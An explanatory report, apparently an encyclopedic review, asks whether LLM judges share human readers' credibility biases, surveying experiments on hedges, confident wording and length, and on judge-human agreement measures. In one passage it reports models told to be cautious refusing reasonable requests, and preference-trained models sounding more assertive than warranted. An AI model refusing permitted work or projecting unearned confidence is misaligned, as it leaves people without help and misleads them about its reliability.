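# Do LLM Judges Share the Trust Biases of Human Readers?

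## What is an LLM judge, and what would it mean for it to share a reader's bias?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores a text or chooses the better of two in place of a human rater. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots, label data and produce feedback for training newer models. They sometimes ask these judges to rate how credible a text is. When people rate credibility, they respond to a text's claims, but also to its tone, its length and the name at the top. An LLM judge would share a reader's bias if it responded to those features in the same way. Its ratings might then mislead anyone who wants to know what to believe, but a judge that responded differently would mislead anyone who took its ratings for a reader's.

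### The three forms of judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up a judge, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents the same three. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a number. A typical prompt asks it to explain its reasoning, then score the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, the judge also receives a reference, which is an answer the evaluator already knows to be good. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) abbreviates these setups as $J(a)$, $J(a,b)$ and $J(a,r)$, where $a$ and $b$ are answers and $r$ is the reference.

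Each form has drawbacks. Ranking $n$ chatbots by pairwise comparison takes $n(n-1)/2$ pairings, which grows quickly. Single scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences between two good answers, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes. A reference answer can help a lot, but only where one exists. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, and it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, that fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 is long superseded, but the failure still matters here because GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions even to some problems it could solve when asked separately.

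The reasons for using an LLM judge are mostly speed and cost. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran five 2026 LLMs as pairwise judges and paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgments, with a typical wait of three to six seconds for each judgment. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study of clinical documents in which a judge cut evaluation time by 96% compared with human experts. A judge also writes out reasons for its score, although those reasons may not be what produced it. Besides ranking chatbots, judges are used in model training and data labelling, according to Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, who doubt that the human scores used to validate judges are always valid.

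One reason to expect a language model to rate text as a person does is how developers train chat models. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next piece of text over a very large collection of writing, and they then usually tune it on examples of good responses. Next they collect preference data, or records of which of two answers a human rater chose, and use them to train a reward model, typically an LLM with its text output replaced by a single score for an answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the chat model more likely to produce answers with high reward scores. Zheng and colleagues treated this training as a reason to use such models in place of people. It is equally a reason to suspect that the models learn raters' weaknesses as well as their tastes, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls that inevitable for judges tuned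 on human ratings.

### Credibility, correctness and the two jobs of a judge

Perceived credibility is how believable or trustworthy a reader finds a text. Correctness is whether the text's claims are true or match a reference answer. *Credibility*, Rieh and Danielson's review of research across several disciplines, treats credibility as a quality that people perceive in a source, roughly its believability. It distinguishes credibility from accuracy and from trust in the sense of relying on something at one's own risk. One type it describes, surface credibility, comes from simple inspection of features such as a book's cover or the kind of language someone uses, so a false text can have plenty of it.

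Correctness is relatively easy to grade. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had three people use reference answers to mark short answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect. On average, each person agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Perceived credibility has no reference answers. The closest substitute is ratings from actual readers, which differ from reader to reader.

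A request to "rate the credibility of this text from 1 to 10" is ambiguous. It could mean predicting how much readers will trust the text, which is useful to a health agency testing drafts of a leaflet. It could also mean judging how much the text deserves trust, which is useful to someone filtering search results for reliable pages. The correct ratings differ whenever readers trust a text more or less than it deserves.

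Human annotators, too, can be asked either for their own view or to apply a standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and any two members agreed 73.9% of the time on average. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreement rose to 93.7%. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and agreement was 72.5%, no higher than in the first group. Without detailed guidelines, people asked to apply a standard seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. A one-line prompt asking an LLM judge to rate credibility may have the same problem, and it is unclear whose opinion the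 rating would then reflect.

Suppose readers trust a text more when it sounds confident, whether or not it is right, and the judge's scores rise by the same amount for the same reason. This shared bias helps the judge predict readers' trust, since a judge without it would score confident nonsense lower than readers do. But it is a serious defect when the judge is used to assess which texts deserve trust, and checking the judge against human ratings would never reveal it because those ratings have the same bias.

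Researchers already use the word "bias" for both jobs without always marking the difference. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the judge as a predictor of which answer a human prefers. Take a group of cases $g$, say those where the first answer is the longer one, and sort them into bands $b$ by how confident the judge was in the first answer. Let $p_{g,b}$ be the share of cases in a band where the human preferred the first answer, and $c_{g,b}$ the judge's average confidence in it over the same cases. The judge's bias on the group is then

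$$\max_{b}\left|p_{g,b}-c_{g,b}\right|,$$

the largest gap between human choice and judge confidence in any band. If people favour long answers and the judge's confidence matches their choices in every band, the gap is zero and so is the bias. Lukassen and colleagues count differently. They add an irrelevant feature to one of two answers and record a bias when the judge's verdict changes clearly more often than it does on a plain repeat of the same prompt. What people would have done with the same pair does not enter into it. A judge that is exactly as gullible as its readers therefore passes the first test and can fail the second badly.

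The choice affects how to correct a judge. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, point out that if the goal is to match people, corrections have to be relative to people's preferences. Removing the influence of a feature that both people and the judge value can make them agree less.

### The cue effect

A cue is a feature that can change trust in a text without changing the text's claims. A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", signals uncertainty, while a confidence marker, such as "I am confident that", signals confidence. An answer with neither is a plain answer. Other cues include length, citations, and source labels, which are statements shown with the text about who or what wrote it.

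To measure what a cue does, an experimenter needs counterfactual pairs: two versions of a text that differ only in the cue. Call the version without the cue $x_i$ and the version with it $x_i'$, for texts $i = 1,\dots,n$. Let $H$ be the average rating from readers and $J$ the rating from the judge, averaged over repeated runs if its scores vary. The cue effects are

$$\Delta_H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(x_i')-H(x_i)\right],\qquad \Delta_J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(x_i')-J(x_i)\right].$$

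The value is positive when the cue raises trust and negative when it lowers trust. The difference $\Delta_J-\Delta_H$ is how far the judge over- or under-reacts compared with readers. If readers use a five-point scale and the judge a hundred-point one, the two effects first need a common unit, such as the standard deviation of each set of ratings. For models that return probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues similarly average the shift in the probability of the answer that carries the cue. They compare this average with a noise floor, which is how far the probability moves when they send the same prompt again.

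The pairs matter because, in naturally occurring text, hedged answers may also be shorter or address harder questions. Maia Polo and colleagues worked with such text and call their estimates associations rather than causal effects. Clean pairs are harder to build for some cues than for others. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) starts from one fixed answer to a common-sense question and produces variants of it. Adding a note that the text is raw AI output, unreviewed by any human, leaves the answer unchanged. Changing its emotional tone or length requires a rewrite, which can also alter clarity. Human raters in that study saw no measurable change in quality from the rewrites, a result the study uses as a check on its materials. One could also read this result as a rough estimate that $\Delta_H$, for quality rather than credibility, is about zero.

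Suppose the cue is a hedge and the effects, where there are any, are one point. There are then four broad outcomes.

| Outcome | $\Delta_H$ | $\Delta_J$ | As a prediction of readers' trust | As a verdict on what deserves trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both show the effect | −1 | −1 | Accurate | Wrong, in the way readers are |
| Only readers show it | −1 | 0 | One point too high for hedged texts | Unaffected by the hedge |
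| Only the judge shows it | 0 | −1 | One point too low for hedged texts | Wrong, where readers are not |
| Opposite signs | −1 | +1 | Two points too high for hedged texts | Wrong, in the other direction |

The first row describes a shared bias, where the cue effect has the same sign and a similar size in readers and in the judge. Real results will often fall between rows, with effects that have the same sign but quite different sizes. Because $\Delta_H$ is an average, it can also be near zero when a cue appeals to half the readers and puts off the other half.

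The last column of the table rests on the assumption that the cue carries no information about correctness, which is easy to get wrong. If a writer hedges only when unsure, the hedging is evidence that the answer may be wrong, and a lower rating may be sensible. Lukassen and colleagues had a version of this problem with citations. The citations in their study were invented, and some were implausible, so they could not tell whether a model that rated an answer lower because of a citation was biased or exercising good judgment.

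### Why agreement on ratings is not enough

Most comparisons of judges with people do not report cue effects. They report agreement, usually in one of two forms. Correlation (here Pearson's $r$) measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together along a straight line, from −1 to 1. Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters choose the same category beyond what chance would give:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

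with $p_o$ the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), for example, reports correlation for continuous ratings and simple accuracy against the majority vote for categories.

The correction for chance can be large. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 73.9% agreement in the first group corresponded to a kappa of only 0.20 (they used Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters), because people who called most posts harmless would have agreed about two thirds of the time by chance. Similarly, Thakur and colleagues found that some judges agreed with people on a high percentage of answers but gave overall scores that were 10 to 20 points off. Either measure also needs a human baseline. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each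 other, wherever that figure exists.

None of this shows whether a judge shares readers' biases. Suppose four texts each come in a plain and a hedged version. Readers give both versions of a text the same score. The judge gives the plain versions the same scores as readers do, but scores each hedged version one point lower.

| Text | Readers, plain | Readers, hedged | Judge, plain | Judge, hedged |
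|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

The cue effects are $\Delta_H=0$ and $\Delta_J=-1$, so the judge has a bias that readers lack, and it shows on every single text. For the correlation over all eight ratings, take deviations from the means (5 for readers, 4.5 for the judge). The squared deviations sum to 40 and 42, and the products to 40, so

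$$r=\frac{40}{\sqrt{40\times 42}}\approx 0.98.$$

That correlation would be a good result for most published judges. It is so high because the texts differ from each other by up to six points, so a one-point penalty barely lowers it. Even a two-point penalty would leave $r$ at about 0.91. Kappa can be even less sensitive to the penalty. If the evaluator sorts the ratings into "trustworthy" (5 or more) and "not trustworthy", readers and judge put each of the eight versions in the same category, and kappa is a perfect 1.

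But if this judge compares the plain and hedged versions of the same text side by side, and its choices follow its scores, it will pick the plain version all four times, while readers would call each pair a tie. An evaluator who used it to compare a chatbot that hedges with an otherwise identical one that doesn't would find that it always preferred the one that doesn't, a preference no reader shares.

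A judge can also share readers' bias while disagreeing with them about which texts are better. Suppose readers, like the judge, take one point off for the hedge, but the judge ranks the texts in the opposite order, giving the plain versions 8, 6, 4 and 2. The correlation is now about −0.90, which would rule the judge out for any purpose, even though the two cue effects are identical.

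## What makes human readers trust a text more than its content warrants?

Confident wording and extra length make readers think a text is more likely to be right, even when these features are unrelated to its accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on chatbot answers, where researchers can change an answer's tone and then check its facts. These experiments measure the human cue effect, $\Delta_H$, which a judge's cue effect has to match. But a cue does not have a single $\Delta_H$, because people can miss more errors in a text, or follow its advice less often, while reporting the same level of trust in it.

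### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people miss more mistakes in chatbot answers that sound confident. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. An instruction placed before each request asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" style, an authoritative and persuasive style, simple language, or complex language. Crowdworkers who could not see these instructions marked 1,500 outputs for several kinds of error and were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

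The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the three researchers marked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error according to each count.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
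| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in assertive outputs as in cautious ones, while crowdworkers found less than a third as many. Crowdworkers marked errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in ordinary outputs, more than half as often in cautious ones, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Complex language did not significantly affect how often crowdworkers marked errors.

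As a side effect, the cautious instruction raised the share of outputs that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%, and crowdworkers tended to mark these refusals as irrelevant and badly formatted too. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, including the table above, and found much the same pattern when they included them. This deals with the most obvious confound, but the cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Some also answered a different question, as when a model asked how to make sloe gin offered to explain ordinary gin instead.

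So these are not counterfactual pairs. The researchers' own marks partly make up for this, because they account for real differences in error rates between the styles. But the researchers, who served as the "experts", knew the hypothesis and concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, their bias could explain the result only if they had marked assertive outputs in particular much too harshly.

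Readers' error marks also seem to depend on their general impression of the answer. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer written for a different request, they reported more factual errors in it, although the guidelines told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A separate group gave overall quality scores, which correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness. In an earlier round of the study, a refusal lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did. At any given quality score, answers from Llama 2, a Meta model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, were more assertive than other models' answers. The researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that such training rewards tone.

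### What a hedge does to a reader

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) took real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and changed only the opening words. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No", either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The study assigned the hedges at random, so they carried no information about whether an answer was correct.

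| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

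First-person hedges lowered agreement, confidence and willingness to use the system, and raised accuracy. None of the differences between impersonal hedges and plain answers was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording of a hedge matters and that the first person has the stronger effect. The evidence for this is a bit weaker than it looks, because when they compared the two hedged groups with each other, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. Agreement also fell more between plain and hedged answers in the impersonal group (84.7% to 70.9%) than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%, not significant).

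One possible explanation is that a first-person hedge lowers trust in the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while an impersonal hedge affects only the answer it is attached to. Participants' written comments afterwards fit this explanation. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, where people more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources.

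Randomly placed hedges made people more accurate, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported using their own internet search on 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2%. But hedges fell far short of removing overreliance. On the four questions the system got wrong, people with no AI were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw only plain answers were right 33.0% of the time.

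*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports larger effects from a study in which 210 people judged moves in a puzzle game. With generic messages about a move, people rated its chance of being correct at 77.6 out of 100 and accepted 78.3% of wrong moves. With hedged messages, the figures were 56.1 and 36.4%. Messages that described the move in more detail also lowered both figures, to 67.3 and 57.1%, so hedging was not the only factor. Hedged messages also helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. In a smaller group, messages were hedged based on a threshold of measured uncertainty. People in this group accepted fewer wrong moves than those shown generic messages, but they did not get similarly better at telling right moves from wrong ones.

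### Length, and what readers can tell from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured overtrust more directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). They showed 301 people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, have long been superseded, but the relevant findings are about the readers.

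The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. They used two measures. Expected calibration error sorts $N$ estimates into bands $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\right|.$$

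The second, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence $C$ than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}}I(C_i>C_j),$$

where $i$ runs over the $N_{+}$ right answers, $j$ over the $N_{-}$ wrong ones, and $I$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5.

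With the models' default explanations, participants had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Participants' estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. Some of that overconfidence may reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so anyone who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC as easily. Participants who thought they knew a topic well were no better at estimating the model's accuracy on it.

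In a second experiment, the same team varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. For all three models, people's estimates rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Estimates were also higher with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than with short ones (34 words), and lowest with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The longer explanations gave more reasons, but these did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

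A hedge can help a reader who has no other way of judging an answer, if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both calibration and AUC improved, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Participants followed the model in 82% of responses overall, and seem to have lacked the knowledge to do better when they doubted it. But in the medical experiment, people improved even though the hedges were random, probably because they could look things up.

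In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hedge at the right times, using 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of its repeated answers that did not contradict the sentence, then averaged this over all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, a phrase's average was off by 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order across datasets, but much of this stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

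Readers distinguish between degrees of confidence in how an answer is worded. In a trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% that began "I'm sure it's".

### Can hedging raise trust?

There is little evidence that hedging can raise trust. In the medical experiment, answers with impersonal hedges scored slightly higher than plain answers on trustworthiness and willingness to use the system, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of a music recommender in which accurate signals of confidence, including uncertainty, increased trust the most. A few of their participants suspected that the system hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". Hedging might raise trust if readers take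 it as a sign of honesty.

In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read a hedged and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after a chain of AI systems had retold it. Retelling made the hedged text more assertive, and readers found it more credible. But they also found the already assertive text more credible after retelling, with gains across the two texts of 0.5 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. General polish, rather than the loss of hedges, may therefore explain much of the hedged text's gain.

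### Four measures that can disagree

"Trust" in these experiments covers stated attitudes, reliance on advice, detection of errors and choices between answers. Questionnaires alone measure two kinds of attitude. The version printed in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes the statement "I would characterise the AI system as honest" and another about feeling comfortable acting on its information. In Kim and colleagues' study, which adapted the same scale, first-person hedges lowered scores for the second kind of statement but not the first. People's reports of what they did can also be unreliable. Participants reported using their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two thirds of answers but clicked on a link for only about one third, though some may have counted reading the links' titles.

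*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with the clearest split between measures. Each of 800 participants saw one picture and scenario, with a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct in it was acceptable. In some versions, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone by swapping words, such as "might" for "definitely". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

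A confident tone cut the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone ($e^{-0.49}\approx 0.61$). It changed agreement by only −0.08 and trust by 0.00, both on seven-point scales, so an evaluator who measured only trust would have concluded that tone had no effect. Some of the drop in reported errors may be fewer false alarms, since the estimate averages over flawed and flawless reasoning, and 15.5% of people reported an error in the flawless version. Agreement and trust correlated at 0.82, and both correlated negatively with error detection. People seem to have trusted the system largely because they liked its verdict. This may be why tone affected agreement in the medical experiment but not in this one, since most people have a view on a moral question before they read the reasoning, but few know the answer to an obscure medical question.

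Other features affect trust when readers choose between two answers. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two responses they found more trustworthy, and many picked the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. Human preference data also consists of such comparisons, which is a reason to doubt that it measures the same thing as a credibility rating.

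### What a judge would have to reproduce

A single credibility score from 1 to 10 can't match all three of these reader responses, so an evaluator who wants an LLM judge to stand in for readers has to decide which one it should predict. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered agreement by 6.1 percentage points and confidence in the answer by 0.29 points out of five, but had almost no effect on belief that the system is trustworthy.

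The judge would also need to share readers' ignorance. People with an AUC of about 0.59 can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, while a current LLM knows the answers to many trivia and medical questions. If it lowers its score whenever it spots a false claim, it will underestimate how much readers trust false but confident text. It may sometimes miss the same errors as readers, which would help. When Park and colleagues gave models the same error-detection task as people, the models also caught contradictions and invented details much more reliably than missing steps.

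Matching the average cue effect is not enough either, because the effect can depend on whether the text is right. The medical questions had yes-or-no answers, so when the system was wrong, anyone who also answered wrong had agreed with it. The exploratory accuracy figures therefore imply that a first-person hedge lowered agreement by 3.0 points when the system was right and by 8.4 points when it was wrong. A judge that subtracted 5.7 points in both cases would match the average but still overestimate how many people follow a hedged wrong answer.

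The circumstances of reading may also affect trust. In the three main experiments, on assertive wording, medical hedges and length, participants knew that a machine had written the text and had no reference answer to compare it with. The effects could be quite different if the text carried a human author's name, or if graders could compare it with a correct answer. Earlier answers may matter too. If first-person hedges lower trust in a system's later, unhedged answers, then predicting how readers will rate one of those later answers requires the earlier ones, which a judge doesn't see when it receives each answer in a fresh prompt.

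## How closely do judges' ratings of a text match human ratings of its credibility?

One of the most direct tests found only a weak match between an LLM judge's ratings and human ratings. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to filter short news-style texts that language models had written when asked for misinformation about elections, health, finance and similar topics. The judge scored from 0 to 1 how believable each text would feel to an average reader, and predicted whether people would share it. Two people who could not see the judge's scores then rated 180 of the texts from 1 to 5 for how trustworthy each would feel to an average reader.

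The correlation between the judge's credibility score and the average human rating was 0.222. The filter accepted 120 of the texts and rejected 60. People rated the accepted texts 3.237 on average and the rejected ones 2.950, a gap of less than a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings. The AUC was 0.594, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted text had a higher human rating than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half.

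The filter's decisions don't measure credibility alone, because a text had to score at least 0.60 for credibility and also seem likely to spread, and most rejections came from the second condition. The correlation avoids this problem by using only the credibility score. But the texts were rather alike, which lowers correlations. Despite the request for misinformation, an audit of 150 accepted texts found 114 that were true and none that was verifiably false. On more varied material, GPT-4o-mini gave credible news items an average of 5.20 out of 7 and claims that fact-checkers had found false an average of 2.77, though it may have recognised some of those claims from its training. This gap shows that the model can separate very different texts, but not that its scores follow readers' ratings.

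### How much of the mismatch is human noise?

The two people did not agree very well with each other either. Their average ratings were 3.53 and 2.75, a difference nearly three times as large as the one between accepted and rejected texts. Because both people rated every text, a constant difference between them shifts every text's average by the same amount and does not affect the correlation between judges' and human ratings. But the two people also ranked the texts differently, which does weaken that correlation. The rank correlation between their own ratings was only 0.438.

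Disagreement of this kind limits how well any judge can do. If $R_H$ and $R_J$ are the reliabilities of the human and judge scores, meaning the share of each score's variance that would reappear on a repeat measurement, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_H R_J},\qquad R_H=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of raters whose ratings go into the average and $\rho$ is the agreement between any two of them. For this experiment $k=2$. Depending on the measure of agreement, $\rho$ is 0.39 or 0.44, which gives an $R_H$ of 0.56 to 0.61. Even a judge that perfectly reproduced everything the two raters had in common could therefore not be expected to correlate with their average above $\sqrt{R_H}$, or about 0.75 to 0.78. The observed 0.222 is far below this ceiling, and dividing by the ceiling raises it only to about 0.3.

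It may be fairer to compare the judge with a third human rater. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two raters, a third person who agreed with each of them equally well would correlate with their average at $\rho/\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, or about 0.47 to 0.52. With 180 texts, the uncertainty range for the judge's correlation is roughly 0.08 to 0.36, so the judge did worse than a typical third rater would have.

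Kanaan and colleagues also ran a version of the test with much less noise in the human judgments. Two people compared 200 pairs of texts on the same topic and chose the one an ordinary reader would find more trustworthy. This time they agreed on 87% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.786. In 46 of the pairs where they agreed on a winner, the filter had accepted one text and rejected the other. They preferred the accepted text in 29 of these (63%), which is not significantly better than chance. They evidently saw something in these texts that the judge mostly missed, although 46 pairs is a small number and the sharing condition affects this result too.

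### Tasks with a reference answer

GPT-4o-mini matches people far better on other tasks. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 LLMs grade 1,994 answers to questions about documents. GPT-4o-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.804 with human scores, which put it near the bottom of the 36 judges that reached 0.80. The best judge reached 0.880. The judges and three human annotators compared each answer with a reference answer. The annotators gave 1 if the answer fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it did so partly, and 0 if it failed or contradicted the facts. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801.

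The same model had a correlation of 0.22 with human ratings in one study and 0.80 in the other. The reference answer probably explains much of the difference, since raters who disagree can recheck an answer against the reference but have nothing similar to check when they judge how trustworthy a claim would feel. Other differences also favoured a higher correlation in the second study. Its annotators were professionals who had studied worked examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot. Its answers also varied a lot in quality, because the models that wrote them had sometimes seen the right document and sometimes no document at all. Either way, a judge's record at grading correctness is a poor guide to how well it will predict perceived credibility.

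Han, Titericz and colleagues require more than a high correlation, even for correctness. They also checked whether each judge's average kappa with the three annotators fell within one standard deviation of the annotators' average kappa with each other. Of the 36 judges, 23 fell within this range and four were above it. OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model was among the nine that failed by falling below it, with a correlation of 0.809 but a kappa of 0.720. The range is rather rough because three annotators form only three pairs, and a standard deviation based on three numbers is unstable.

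### What averaging hides

Agreement usually looks better when researchers average ratings over many texts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides an example with recent judges. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts from 25 models and had a panel of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate them for five traits. For 300 of the replies, 151 people rated the same traits, with about three ratings per reply. None of the traits is credibility, but "boldness" covers sounding confident and opinionated, and "guardedness" covers caution and refusals.

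The table compares human ratings of those 300 replies with the judge panel's. The middle column gives an intraclass correlation, which is like an ordinary correlation but also falls when one set of ratings is higher overall.

| Trait | Single replies (intraclass correlation) | Averages for each model (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 |
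| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Ordinary correlations for single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, so switching measures does not explain the improvement from averaging.

A human rating depends partly on which model wrote the reply, but also on the particular reply and the rater. Models had a median of 37 human ratings each, and averaging a model's ratings reduces the effect of individual replies and raters. Contreras estimated that these averages had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62. Given these reliabilities and $k=37$, the formula for $R_H$ implies that the model's identity explained only about 1% to 4% of the variation in single human ratings. The agreement of 0.57 between judges and people on boldness therefore concerns small average differences between models, and they could still disagree considerably about individual replies.

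Even these correlations are somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover low, middle and high judge scores evenly, which widens the range of scores and tends to raise correlations. With the judges' scores for all 2,500 replies, the model-level correlation for guardedness was 0.63 instead of 0.78, and the average over the five traits was 0.51.

Whether agreement between averaged ratings is good enough depends on the use. An evaluator comparing how trustworthy readers find 25 chatbots can average over hundreds of answers. A rating of a whole news outlet also summarises many articles. But a health agency choosing between two drafts of a leaflet has only one text of each kind, so the single-text figures are the relevant ones.

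Noise in human ratings can also make people look less sensitive to a feature than they are. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and people's at 0.44, which Contreras interprets as judges relying much more on length. But the human averages for verbosity had a reliability of 0.31, which limits their correlation with anything to about 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by that limit roughly corrects for the noise and gives 0.79, which suggests that much of the apparent difference may be due to noise. The cue effect $\Delta_H$ doesn't have this problem, since random noise makes an average difference less precise without shrinking it.

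### The limits of five models

Averaging ratings over texts helps only if there are enough averages to compare. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to state in one sentence what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, judged every sentence. Three people rated each sentence in a sample of 60 for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

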